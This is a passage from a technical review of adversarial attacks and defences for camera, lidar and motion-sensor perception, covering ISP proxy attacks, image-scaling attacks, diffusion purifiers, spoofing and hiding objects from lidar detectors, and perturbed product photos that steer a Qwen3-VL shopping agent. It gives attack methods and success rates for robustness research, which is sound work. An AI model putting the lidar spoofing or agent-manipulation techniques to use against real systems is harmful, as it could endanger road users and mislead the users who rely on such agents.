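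Their defence has three parts. A small network, F, estimates the RAW image from the RGB image. A second network, G, then converts the RAW estimate to RGB, and a conventional software ISP, S, does the same conversion separately. The classifier receives a weighted average of the two results:

0.7 · G(F(x)) + 0.3 · S(F(x))

Zhang and colleagues trained F and G on 20,000 pairs of RAW and RGB images, none of them adversarial. They included S partly to restore fine detail and partly because it has no gradient. Without S, an attacker who knew the weights of F and G could follow the gradient through the whole defence.

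The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet101 classifier. In the middle column, the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence, and changes each pixel value by up to 4/255.

| Defence | PGD against the classifier alone | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 21.74% | 0.08% |
| Random resizing and padding | 27.75% | 2.66% |
| Deleting and smoothly refilling pixels | 44.35% | 6.39% |
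| Denoising network (HGD) | 50.05% | 0.03% |
| Mapping to RAW and back | 66.17% | 38.85% |

The defence also worked on other tasks without retraining. For object detection on the Pascal VOC photographs, the standard precision score under PGD attack was 60.2 with this defence and 47.2 with the best alternative.

The RAW stage seems to matter to the defence. When Zhang and colleagues trained on artificial RAW images, made by rearranging RGB images and adding noise, accuracy under PGD fell from 66.17% to 47.29%. Accuracy also fell steadily as they mapped the image to later stages of the ISP instead, from 59.83% with the demosaiced image to 50.91% with an image that had already been tone-corrected. But the attacker in these comparisons did not know about the defence. Mapping an image through RAW may simply change it more, so that a perturbation made for the unprocessed image no longer works.

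The 38.85% under BPDA is better evidence, though it may still be too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues modified their method at inference time for this test, so the figure may not exactly describe the defence in the middle column. BPDA also works best when a processing step's output is close to its input, and converting an image to RAW and back may change it too much for that. An attacker who knew the design could use the true gradients of F and G and train a differentiable substitute for S.

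### Attacking through the camera's own processor

A study by Phan and colleagues, also co-written by Heide, shows how to build such a substitute. They attacked two commercial ISPs, the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, whose internal algorithms are secret. Their attacker knows the classifier and can run images through the ISP, but cannot inspect the ISP's workings. Unlike the attacker in the RAW defence, this one adds the perturbation before the ISP processes the image.

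They first trained a neural network, the proxy, to produce the same RGB images as the real ISP from the same RAW data. The proxy's images looked right, but its gradients often led to weak attacks. They therefore used the proxy to compute perturbed RAW images, ran these images through the real ISP, and trained the proxy further on the results. The proxy thus learned how the ISP responds to the small changes an attacker makes, as well as to ordinary photographs. Attacks on lidar systems use similar substitutes for preprocessing steps that have no gradients.

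The same technique can single out one type of camera. Let f be the attacked pipeline of ISP and classifier, fᵢ the pipelines to leave alone, and t the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker minimises

L(f(x + δ), t) + Σ L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))

The first term pushes the attacked pipeline towards the wrong label, and the others keep the remaining pipelines close to their original predictions. All the pipelines use the same classifier. The table compares this camera-specific attack with an ordinary one on ImageNet photographs, for the two commercial ISPs and two simple software ISPs.

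| ISP under attack | Ordinary attack: success / errors with other ISPs | Camera-specific attack: success / errors with other ISPs |
|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% / 28.4–39.7% | 92.2% / 0–4.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 | 94.4% / 14.5–34.3% | 93.8% / 0–4.8% |
| Demosaicing and smoothing | 97.3% / 18.9–94.3% | 97.3% / 0–4.7% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% / 23.3–40.4% | 98.2% / 0–4.8% |

In the ordinary attack, a perturbation made for one ISP usually failed with another, which explains why an ISP can look like a defence. The exception was the smoothing ISP, where 94.3% of the perturbations made for it also worked on the ISP that only demosaics. In the dark parts of one image, the ARM chip suppressed a perturbation made for the Movidius chip, but attacks designed for the ARM chip succeeded 94.4% of the time. An attacker who can experiment with the same model of camera can find perturbations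 that its ISP does not remove.

These attacks change RAW data digitally, so the attacker needs access to the camera between its sensor and its ISP. Phan and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls only what the camera sees. They showed perturbed photographs on a monitor in front of the camera and trained the proxy to imitate the lens, sensor and ISP together. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with the intended lens and less than 10% of the time with a different one. It seems to exploit how each lens transmits some fine patterns better than others. A monitor that fills the camera's view gives an attacker much more control than a sticker on a road sign would, so the 90% success rate can't be assumed for attacks on the street.

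### When resizing creates the harmful image

Most networks accept images of one fixed size, so software has to shrink a large photograph first. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps only some of the pixels. Shrinking an image of 2736 by 1824 pixels this way until its shorter side is 480 pixels keeps only about 7% of its pixels. An attacker who changes just those pixels can hide a second picture in the photograph. For example, a person may see a dog with faint speckles in the full image while the network receives a picture of a cat.

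Earlier researchers had carried out this image-scaling attack on RGB images, and Li and Chen moved it to RAW data. Let S be the original photograph after the ISP, A the attacked one after the ISP, and O what remains of A after scaling. T is the picture that the attacker wants the network to receive. The attack searches for RAW data that minimise

‖S − A‖² + c · ‖T − O‖²

with each term divided by the number of pixels it covers. The first term keeps the full-size image inconspicuous, and the second makes the scaled image match T. A larger c makes the scaled image more convincing but leaves more visible traces in the large one.

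The attacker must know the scaling method and the network's input size, but not the network. For an ISP without usable gradients, Li and Chen trained a proxy, as Phan and colleagues had done. They made 100 attacked RAW images for OpenISP, a software ISP, and in every case the classifier gave the scaled image the same label as T. The attack also succeeded every time against three standard networks and a commercial animal classifier from Baidu, assuming the images first went through OpenISP. Not every successful attack was well hidden. With bicubic scaling, which blends nearby pixels, the change to the full-size image exceeded Li and Chen's own limit for one of the five hidden pictures.

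Processing enables this attack rather than suppressing it, because the harmful picture becomes recognisable only after processing. Filtering the RAW data with a local average or median reduced the attack's success to zero, but the network still misclassified some of the photographs because the filter had mixed the altered pixels with the original ones. Li and Chen also did not test the filter against an attacker who had prepared for it. Scaling that averaged every pixel in a block would be a more direct remedy, since the attacker would have to change most of the photograph to change the result.

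### Purification with generative models

A generative model learns what natural images look like, so it might be able to replace an attacked image with a similar natural one. PixelDefend, an early defence, searched near the input for the image to which its model assigned the highest probability. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack and argued that the process was too long for attackers to compute useful gradients through it. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradients with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%.

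Most later purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, the standard example, adds enough noise to the input to mask a small perturbation without hiding the object, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that later tests with better gradients put the figure near 46%.

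The early figures were high partly because most researchers treated BPDA as the strongest attack on a purifier, a practice that *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questions. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this was a mistake. Treating blurring or JPEG as if it did nothing gives a good gradient, because these steps barely change an image. The same approximation gives a poor gradient for diffusion purifiers, which make large structured changes even to clean images.

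Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected several errors in how earlier studies computed exact gradients. They also objected to testing each attacked image only once, because the purifier draws new noise every time and an attacker who can resubmit an image needs to succeed only once. Their attacker knows the purifier and the classifier but not the noise. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a classifier protected by DiffPure labelled only 17.19% of images correctly in all ten attempts. When the defender instead purified each image ten times and took a majority vote, accuracy under attack was 39.45%. The corresponding figures under BPDA were higher, at 32.81% and 72.27%.

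They then designed an attack that survives the added noise. Ordinary perturbations change neighbouring pixels independently, so noise easily masks them. The new attack smooths its changes across neighbouring pixels and limits their size by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of an l∞ budget. Even with majority voting, accuracy fell to 3.13% or less on CIFAR-10 and to 0.39% or less on ImageNet. The new attack can make larger changes to individual pixels, so the drop from 39.45% is not due only to a better search. A perceptual limit is still reasonable for images, since the limit is meant to keep people from noticing the changes.

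Attacks of this kind take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a successful attack on a weaker diffusion purifier that ran for two days on two data-centre graphics processors. The attack started with 64 correctly classified images, and worst-case accuracy was 14.1% after 100 steps. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that making attacks slower to compute should not count as robustness, because the same perturbations remain available.

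### How much purifiers really suppress

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean ones, although it is usually explained as moving them closer. On CIFAR-10, the l2 distance between attacked and clean images was about 1.1 before purification and 3.6 afterwards. Most of this movement came from the purifier's random noise, which affected the result about 170 times as much as the differences between slightly perturbed versions of an image.

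They then fixed the noise and gave it to the attacker to find out what the purifier does apart from this randomness. The purifier shrank a cloud of slightly perturbed images from a radius of 1.0 to 0.24, so purifiers do suppress perturbations, but around a shifted version of the image. Accuracy under PGD was 23.7% with the fixed noise, compared with 71.9% when the noise varied and 59.3% when it varied and the attacker averaged over it. With fixed noise, the attacker knows random numbers that a real defender would keep secret. The 23.7% therefore measures suppression, and the rest of the apparent robustness came from the attacker's difficulty in finding the right direction to perturb the image.

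The amount of shrinking predicted this remaining robustness well across different purifiers and noise levels. With very little noise, DiffPure's method shrank random perturbations to 55% of their size, and accuracy was 0.1%. Accuracy was 8.6% when they shrank to 30% and 35.3% when they shrank to 20%. Halving a perturbation helps little if one much smaller than half the original size still fools the classifier. As with any extractor, the shrinking also has to preserve the differences between classes. Liu and Wei found that it mostly preserves them, because purifiers compress changes that make an image look unnatural much more than changes that turn it into another natural image.

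Newer purifiers try to suppress more of the attack without losing the object. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, adjust the image repeatedly at test time, combining estimates from a heavily noised version that hides the attack and a lightly noised version that keeps the detail. They report higher accuracy than earlier purifiers under several adaptive attacks, especially with l∞ budgets. They also warn that an attack must follow the gradient through every adjustment, because omitting some greatly inflates the measured accuracy. Missing gradients also inflated the results for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers reported about 92% accuracy under attack, but Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had not computed the gradient through the guide. With that gradient included, worst-case accuracy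 was below 5%.

### Purifying what a shopping agent sees

Lin and colleagues tested purifiers on larger images, placed before the same Qwen3-VL model. The model is given a web page with five products and has to choose the one the user asked for. The attacker controls the photo of one wrong product and tries to make the model pick that product. The attacker can change each colour value in the photo by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. The table gives the share of correct choices on 60 pages.

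| Processing step | Attacker knows the model only | Attacker also knows the processing step |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, same noise level everywhere | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion, more noise in regions the model attends to | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same, with more noise elsewhere too | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Diffusion purification clearly does better than JPEG here, even against an attacker who knows about it, but the last column probably makes it look better than it is. The attack averaged over only two noise samples per step, whereas Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 on smaller images. Lin and colleagues also treat the diffusion results as upper limits. The strongest setting lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the one above it in the table.

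Choosing the noise level automatically did not help. One purifier estimates how strongly an attacker has altered each part of the image and adds noise accordingly. It failed to distinguish smooth perturbations from ordinary content, so its estimate hardly changed. A fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount was 18.3 percentage points more robust.

Purifiers can also destroy detail that a perception system needs. Diffusion models usually work at a fixed size, such as 256 by 256 pixels. When Lin and colleagues shrank photographs to that size, accuracy at reading text in them fell by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying the photographs in overlapping tiles at full size reduced the loss to 4.0 points but took longer. Each purification of a 960-by-540-pixel web page took about a second on a data-centre graphics processor, and the reported accuracy combines four purifications.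 By comparison, the ARM chip that Phan and colleagues attacked can process up to 100 images of 12 megapixels per second using less than one watt.

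## Do voxels and other lidar encodings protect against attack?

Rounding and averaging are optional for images, but most lidar detectors depend on them to fit a point cloud into a regular grid. These detectors sort the points into cells and describe each cell by a few numbers. This discards the points' exact positions, so it might also discard a small perturbation. The raw input here is the point cloud, and an attacker can move, remove or add points.

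### From points to cells

Baidu's Apollo uses a hand-designed encoding, which Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. The software removes points that lie off the road, then divides the area around the car, seen from above, into 512 by 512 cells. It computes eight numbers for each cell: the count of points, their mean and maximum height, their mean intensity, the intensity of the highest point, whether the cell contains any points, and the cell's direction and distance from the car. Each cell's direction and distance are fixed, so an attacker can influence only the other six numbers. A neural network then estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle, and the software groups likely cells into objects.

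Voxel detectors also divide the space vertically. Many average the coordinates of the points in each voxel, and a network computes further features from these averages and the positions of the occupied voxels. PointPillars, a popular and fast detector, uses vertical columns called pillars. A small network computes features for every point in a pillar, then keeps the largest value of each feature across the pillar. Point-based detectors, such as PointRCNN and 3DSSD, have no grid and compute features from the points and their neighbours.

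To see how a grid responds to small changes, imagine a cell 25 centimetres wide that contains three points, at heights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres.

| Change | Count | Mean height | Maximum height |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.50 m | 0.80 m |
| Middle point moves 5 cm sideways, within the cell | 3 | 0.50 m | 0.80 m |
| Middle point rises 5 cm | 3 | 0.52 m | 0.80 m |
| Highest point rises 5 cm | 3 | 0.52 m | 0.85 m |
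| Highest point moves 1 cm sideways, across the cell's edge | 2 | 0.35 m | 0.50 m |
| Attacker adds a point at 1.5 m | 4 | 0.75 m | 1.50 m |

The encoding erases the 5-centimetre sideways movement, but the 1-centimetre movement across the cell edge changes all three numbers and puts a point 0.8 metres high in a neighbouring cell that was empty. An attacker can therefore exploit points near an edge just as they can exploit pixel values near a rounding boundary. Taking a maximum gives even less protection against added points, because one false point can set the maximum whatever the genuine points are.

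### Spoofed obstacles in Apollo

Cao, Zhou and colleagues tried to make Apollo detect a nonexistent obstacle a few metres ahead of the car. They fired laser pulses at a lidar in the laboratory to find out which false points an attacker can produce. They could reliably place about 60 within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. They then added such points to scans Baidu had recorded on California roads.

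Unoptimised patterns never made Apollo report an obstacle. The researchers replayed patterns from earlier spoofing experiments, placed them in 100 directions around the car and tried 100 random shapes.

To design better patterns, they had to work out how false points change the features. The features of the real and false points do not simply add up. If a cell has c real points with a mean height of m, and the attacker adds c′ points with a mean height of m′, the new mean height is

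(c · m + c′ · m′) / (c + c′)

The new count is c + c′, and the new maximum height is the larger of the two maxima. With these formulas, the attacker can follow the gradient from the network's output back to the false points. Cao and colleagues adjusted each pattern as a whole by rotating it around the lidar, shifting it nearer or farther, and stretching its height.

This left few numbers to optimise, but the loss was bumpy at small scales and almost flat at large ones, so the optimiser often got stuck. Starting it from many positions raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time. In Apollo's simulator, one fake obstacle made the car brake from 43 km/h to a stop within a second, and another kept it waiting at a green light. The researchers did not test the attack on a moving car.

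The encoding even helped the attacker. One fake obstacle made from 20 false points contained 283 points because Apollo had included reflections from the ground. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the top-down maps discarding height information. They suggest removing ground reflections before encoding, or adding features that preserve more height information.

### Shaped objects and missing gradients

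An attacker can also mislead the detector without tampering with the lidar, by building an object with a deceptive shape. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) simulated where each laser beam would hit an object's surface to calculate how changing the shape moves the points. The resulting features are always realisable, because every point comes from a beam hitting a surface.

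Apollo's encoding interrupted this calculation because its point counts, like those of voxels, have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The maximum height it records for each cell depends only on the highest point in that cell.

The researchers replaced the count with a "soft count" that divides each point among the surrounding cells. In one dimension, a point 30% of the way from one cell's centre to the next adds 0.7 to the first cell and 0.3 to the second. Moving the point slightly changes both numbers slightly, so the gradient is no longer zero. They calculated the mean and maximum heights from soft counts in a stack of cells.

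But Apollo would count this point as 1 in one cell and 0 in the other, so a shape that fooled the approximation did not necessarily fool Apollo. They therefore replaced the gradual division with a steep S-shaped curve, which is closer to Apollo's sudden jump but still has a usable slope.

The attack hid an object 50 centimetres wide in 32 of 45 combinations of position and orientation, and one 75 centimetres wide in 23 of 45. A black-box attack, which made random changes to the shape and kept the best ones, hid the smaller object in 28 of the 45 cases and the larger in 16. The missing gradients thus gave Apollo little protection, even from an attacker who did not try to reconstruct them. Cao and colleagues also printed an object and drove a car with a lidar past it. Apollo detected the object in none of 36 frames, but detected an ordinary box of the same size in 12 of 18.

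Similar attacks work on other encodings. In *LiDAttack*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a black-box search to design small objects that hide a nearby target or make a detector mislabel it. They tested PointRCNN, PointPillars and PV-RCNN++, which combines voxels with individual points. The attacks succeeded up to 90% of the time with an added object less than 0.1% of the target's volume, and printed versions worked indoors and outdoors.

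### Why 60 points can pass for a car

Sixty points in a narrow angle can imitate a car, even though a real car a few metres away reflects about 2,000 points and fills about 15 degrees of the lidar's view. Sun and colleagues suspected that this works because detectors also have to recognise cars that are far away or partly hidden, which reflect few points.

Researchers took the lidar points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant cars from KITTI, a dataset of recorded drives, and moved them to 5–8 metres ahead of the lidar. Nothing stood in front of the moved points, so a real car there would have produced far more of them. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN still detected all 200 as cars, with almost unchanged confidence. One pattern that fooled all three had only 38 points.

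An attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about the network, by reproducing the points of a partly hidden car. Reproducing more than 60 points fooled each of the three detectors over 80% of the time. By contrast, 20 patterns optimised for Apollo with the earlier method all failed against the other two detectors. Differences in encoding can therefore stop a pattern designed for one detector, but not one that exploits what all three have learned about cars.

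The encoding still made some difference. Unoptimised laser patterns worked much better against Apollo 5.0 than against PointPillars or PointRCNN, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the information lost in Apollo's top-down maps. PointRCNN gave fake cars lower confidence than PointPillars did, and attacks on it weakened faster when the researchers distorted the pattern. When they added two patterns produced with real lasers in the laboratory to KITTI scans, the patterns fooled PointPillars 98.1% of the time, Apollo 5.0 87.7% and PointRCNN 74.9%.

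Sun and colleagues designed two defences based on the fact that a solid car blocks laser beams. CARLO checks each detected box for empty space and for beams that passed through to something behind it, and it reduced the average success rate of spoofing to 5.5%. Sequential view fusion changes the encoding. A network first processes the scan from the lidar's own viewpoint, where a partly hidden car appears next to the object that hides it, and estimates whether each point belongs to a vehicle. It then passes these scores to an ordinary detector. This reduced the average success rate to 2.3%.

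Two existing detectors that simply added this view as an extra input were as easy to spoof as PointPillars, because they still relied mainly on the top-down or 3D features. An encoding can therefore preserve the evidence that exposes a fake car without the detector learning to use it.

Both defences also resisted attackers who knew about them, but these attackers could only rotate and shift a fixed pattern. Sun and colleagues concede that an attacker who could inject about 1,500 points might imitate a complete car well enough to defeat both defences.

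### Moving, removing and adding points

Spoofing mainly tests whether a detector accepts false points. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) compares encodings more broadly, using three attacks on eight detectors. The first used PGD to move each point by up to 10 centimetres. The second removed the 2% of points to which the loss was most sensitive. The third added 164 points and could shift each one by up to 30 centimetres from a sensitive starting position.

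The table shows how much of its original average precision each detector kept on KITTI. The column for the most damaging attack takes the worst result from all reported tests that moved points by up to 10 centimetres, including those with perturbations designed for other networks.

| Detector | Encoding | Points moved, PGD | Points moved, most damaging attack | Points removed | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
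| SECOND | Voxels | 70.8% | 41.9% | 67.9% | 85.5% |
| Voxel-RCNN | Voxels | 80.2% | 47.8% | 64.8% | 91.5% |
| Part-A² | Voxels | 75.1% | 44.1% | 64.5% | 92.6% |
| PDV | Voxels | 61.6% | 48.9% | 48.1% | 64.1% |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 7.3% | 7.3% | 65.1% | 89.8% |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels and points | 49.8% | 37.7% | 63.2% | 90.6% |
| 3DSSD | Points | 19.1% | 19.1% | 57.8% | 68.3% |
| PointRCNN | Points | 14.4% | 14.4% | 68.5% | 72.9% |

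Under PGD, the four voxel detectors kept 72% of their precision on average, while the two point-based detectors kept only 17%. But PGD was a poor test of the voxel detectors, because the gradient it follows carries no information about which voxels contain points. SECOND evidently relies mostly on that information. Its voxels are only 5 centimetres wide, so many of the points PGD moves end up in a different voxel. When the researchers kept every point assigned to its original voxel, SECOND retained 98.6% of its precision, although the averages inside the voxels had changed.

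When they sorted the moved points into voxels again, the attack sometimes improved detection. With movements of up to 7 centimetres, SECOND's precision rose to 103.2% of its original value. The researchers then moved every point in the direction opposite to the one calculated from the gradient. This worked much better, and the table uses these reversed attacks for the PGD results on voxel detectors. The improvement shows that the original attack was not following a useful gradient, because the voxels were masking it.

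All points in a voxel receive the same gradient and therefore move together, which Zhang and colleagues consider another weakness of the attack. This probably matters less, because moving every point in the same direction is the best way to shift an average.

Perturbations made for other networks did more damage to the voxel detectors than perturbations made for the detectors themselves, which is another sign of gradient masking. SECOND kept 49.8% of its precision under perturbations designed for PointRCNN and 41.9% under those designed for a network that labels individual points. An attack with a smooth approximation of the voxel assignment, like the one used against Apollo, might do even more damage, but Zhang and colleagues did not try one.

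Even under the most damaging attack, the voxel detectors kept 42% to 49% of their precision, compared with 14% to 19% for the point-based ones. Voxels seem to give some real protection against small point movements, but much less than the PGD results suggest. The threat from these movements is also mostly digital. *OBJVanish* (2025) notes that spoofing requires special equipment and expertise, and that moving chosen points requires access to the sensor's data. It is simpler for an attacker to put a shaped object on the road.

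Voxels gave no clear advantage when the attacker removed points. Removing the 2% of points that mattered most to PDV left all eight detectors with 44% to 53% of their precision. When the attacker added points, three of the voxel detectors did better than the point-based ones, but PDV, which also uses voxels, did worse. The better results for those three conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that point-based features resist spoofing better, perhaps because Sun and colleagues tried to create one convincing car, while Zhang and colleagues tried to disrupt detection across the whole scan.

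### Is it the encoding or the architecture?

The eight detectors differ in more than their encodings, and PointPillars did worst against moved points even though it uses a grid. Zhang and colleagues varied parts of it separately to find out why. Pillar width did not explain the weakness, since PointPillars kept at most 7.5% of its precision under PGD with pillars from 8 to 20 centimetres wide.

The features computed for each point made a large difference. PointPillars normally uses a point's position, its intensity, and its distances from the centre of its pillar and from the average position of the pillar's points.

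| Features of each point | Precision kept when points move by up to 10 cm |
|---|---|
| Position and intensity | 64.3% |
| The same, plus distance from the pillar's average point | 25.2% |
| The same, plus distance from the pillar's centre | 11.6% |
| All of these | 7.3% |

The rest of the network was the same in all four versions, so the encoding caused most of the weakness. A likely reason is that positions vary by tens of metres, while horizontal distances within a pillar vary by only a few centimetres. So a 10-centimetre shift hardly changes a position but can completely change a distance within a pillar.

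PDV's weakness also seems to come from its use of the number of points inside a proposed box to adjust its confidence. An attacker can directly influence that number by adding or removing points. Other aspects of the architecture mattered less. SECOND and PointRCNN have similar numbers of weights but very different robustness, and it made little difference whether a detector found objects in one stage or two.

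Processing the points further did not make up for a weak encoding. Rounding every coordinate to the nearest centimetre raised the precision kept under PGD from 47.3% to only 48.0%, averaged over the eight detectors. Rotating the attacked scan before detection raised PointPillars' figure from 7.3% to 59.5%, but that figure fell to 7.7% when the attacker accounted for the rotation.

Adversarial training was more effective, raising PointPillars' absolute precision under attack from 4.9% to 47.2%. Some other gains look suspicious. After this training, SECOND scored 85.0% on attacked scans but only 65.6% on clean ones. The attack uses the correct positions of objects to choose its perturbation, so the detector may have learned to find objects from traces of the attack.

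More recent studies disagree about whether voxels are more robust than pillars. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) found the voxel detector SECOND less sensitive to moved points than a pillar detector. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues compared two voxel detectors with two pillar detectors in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) and concluded the opposite. In their tests, the voxel detector CenterPoint lost 65.5% of its precision for cars when the attacker moved points, but only 15.1% when points were removed and 3.9% when they were added.

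The choice of attack may explain part of the disagreement. Chandorkar and colleagues avoided FGSM and PGD because the encoding often filters out the noise these attacks produce. They used attacks designed for lidar instead, and expected the one that moves points to work especially well against voxels.

Their comparison also mixes the effect of the encoding with that of the head. They found that detectors without anchors (template boxes that the head adjusts to fit objects) were less robust. Neither of their voxel detectors uses anchors, but one of their two pillar detectors does. The weakness they attribute to voxels may therefore come partly from heads that don't use anchors.

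### Newer lidars and detectors

Spoofing equipment can now inject more points than Sun and colleagues thought necessary to defeat their defences. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports that one laser attack can inject 4,200 points and made PointPillars and SECOND detect false objects 51% to 98% of the time. Another attack used electromagnetic interference to inject 16,000 points. With this many points, an attacker can imitate a fully visible car, so a detector can't identify the fake by its missing points. Some manufacturers have responded by varying the timing of their lidars' pulses or giving the pulses unique patterns, as *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) describes. These measures make the raw input harder to spoof, whichever encoding the detector uses.

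Attackers can also make real objects disappear. In experiments that *ATLAS* cites, interference with a lidar removed 90% to 100% of the points in a chosen sector. A 20-degree sector was enough to erase a whole vehicle at a distance. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) calls hiding objects more dangerous than creating false ones because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. Voxels don't protect against this because an empty voxel looks the same whether beams passed through it or the lidar received no reflection at all. The encoding therefore discards a clue that something is wrong.

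The *ATLAS* benchmark simulates both kinds of attack on recorded drives, using the capabilities measured in such experiments. It adds 100 to 1,000 points in the shape of a vehicle or removes points from sectors 10 to 60 degrees wide. The paper tests nine detectors with various architectures, including some that combine several scans. Detectors that were more accurate on ordinary data tended to perform better when points were removed but to report false vehicles more often. The detectors' rankings on the two attacks were almost reversed, with an R² of 0.87.

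The researchers trace the weakness against false vehicles to a common training method. Developers cut the points of cars and other objects out of recorded scans and paste them into different scenes to give the detector more examples. This teaches the detector to report a car wherever the right cluster of points appears, and a spoofer produces such a cluster. The training method could also explain why PointPillars and PointRCNN became easier to spoof as their accuracy improved during training, as Sun and colleagues found.

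The simulated attack may exaggerate the effect, because it too pastes lidar points from recorded vehicles into new scenes. But the weakness appeared in detectors with very different architectures, so changing the encoding without changing the training data would probably not remove it.

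## Are computed motion features harder to attack than raw inertial signals?

Wearable activity recognition allows a fairly direct comparison because classifiers commonly use either computed features or raw windows. In *Adar*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2019) attacked one of each. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 3.4% for a deep network that used computed features, and from 93.1% to 16.8% for a convolutional network that used the raw signal.

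This result goes against the popular idea that features are harder to attack, since the attack on features did more damage. Assuming the attacks corrected no wrong answers, their success rates were about 96% on features and 82% on raw signals. Neither system is usable after these attacks. Guessing among six equally common activities would give about 17% accuracy, so the convolutional network did no better than guessing and the feature network did far worse.

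The recordings came from 30 people performing six activities while wearing a three-axis accelerometer and a three-axis gyroscope, each sampled 50 times a second. Each 2.56-second window of the recordings overlapped the next by half. A low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and weakens fast ones, separated gravity from the body's acceleration. The first network received 561 features of each window, some describing the readings over time and others their frequencies.

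A window of that length holds 128 readings on each of six axes, or 768 numbers. The 561 features are not many fewer, so the argument that features give an attacker fewer terms to add up hardly applies.

*Adar* used three white-box attacks: FGSM, a version that repeats FGSM in small steps, and a one-step attack aimed at a chosen wrong activity. Against the convolutional network, the repeated version was the most effective for a given limit on perturbation size. Its perturbations also followed the shape of the signal, whereas FGSM's looked like noise of constant size.

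### What differed besides the features

The two networks had different architectures, which could account for part of the gap. A convolutional network slides the same small filters along the whole window, while an ordinary deep network can give every input its own weight. Testing one type of network on both kinds of input would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the features.

The budgets are also in different units, so an equal ε does not mean an equally strong attack. The attack on the features changed each of the 561 numbers as if it were independent of the rest, although they all describe the same 2.56 seconds of movement.

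More importantly, the feature attack bypassed the extractor, so it measured how sensitive the classifier head is to changes in the features, not how well the extractor suppresses changes in the raw readings. To test suppression, an attacker would have to perturb the raw readings and let the software compute the 561 features from them, under the same limits as the attack on the convolutional network, in g for the accelerometer and degrees per second for the gyroscope.

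The main technical obstacle to such a test is that some motion features have poor gradients. The number of times a signal crosses zero stays constant under small changes and then jumps, and the maximum depends on a single reading. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) built smooth versions of many such features, including minimums, maximums, crossing rates and quantiles, in *Feature Anchors for Time-Series Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*. They wanted a network to be able to adjust the features during training, but an attacker could use the same formulas to follow the gradient back to the readings, much as the soft count made possible for lidar cells.

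Evidence from radar favours the more heavily processed input. Radar can recognise activities from the speeds of a person's moving limbs, shown either as a picture of how those speeds change over time or, with more processing, as a diagram of how often each speed recurs. Czerkawski and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of deep neural networks for micro Doppler radar classification*, found that models using the diagram were more resistant to adversarial examples. The problem of units applies here too, and radar data on a walking person has little in common with 561 statistics from a waist sensor. But the result does show that *Adar*'s ranking doesn't hold for all processed motion data.

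In his account of *Adar*, Sah asks whether designers should prefer convolutional networks, since they were more robust and need no hand-designed features. The experiment gives reason to doubt that computed features are harder to attack, but it is too confounded to show that raw signals are.

### Feature changes that no movement could cause

An attacker who edits features one by one can, even with small changes, create a combination that no signal could produce. Suppose a window has a mean of 1.00 g and a maximum of 1.10 g. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 g can raise the mean to 1.06 g and lower the maximum to 1.04 g, but no signal has a mean above its maximum.

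Other impossible combinations are harder to spot. For readings between a minimum a and a maximum b, with mean μ and standard deviation s,

s² ≤ (b − μ)(μ − a)

In the original window, the right-hand side is 0.10 × 0.10, so the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.10 g. An attacker who raises only the standard deviation, from 0.08 g to 0.12 g, stays within the budget, but no signal could have the resulting features. If the attacker also lowers the minimum to 0.87 g and raises the maximum to 1.13 g, the limit rises to 0.13 g, and a device that shakes somewhat harder would produce these values.

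Ruling out impossible features therefore removes only some attacks. How many it removes depends on the features and the budget, so *Adar*'s 3.4% may exaggerate what an attacker at the sensor could achieve, by an unknown amount. An attacker who rewrites features in transit can also use impossible vectors, unless the receiver checks for them. That check has to use the original units, because once software has scaled every feature to a common range, a valid vector can have a scaled mean above its scaled maximum.

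### Limiting an attack by the signal's statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa (2023), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, combine the two kinds of attack. Their method, TSA-STAT, changes the raw signal but sets the budget at the features. If S₁, S₂ and so on are statistics such as the mean, standard deviation and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are), the altered signal X′ must satisfy

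|Sᵢ(X′) − Sᵢ(X)| ≤ εᵢ

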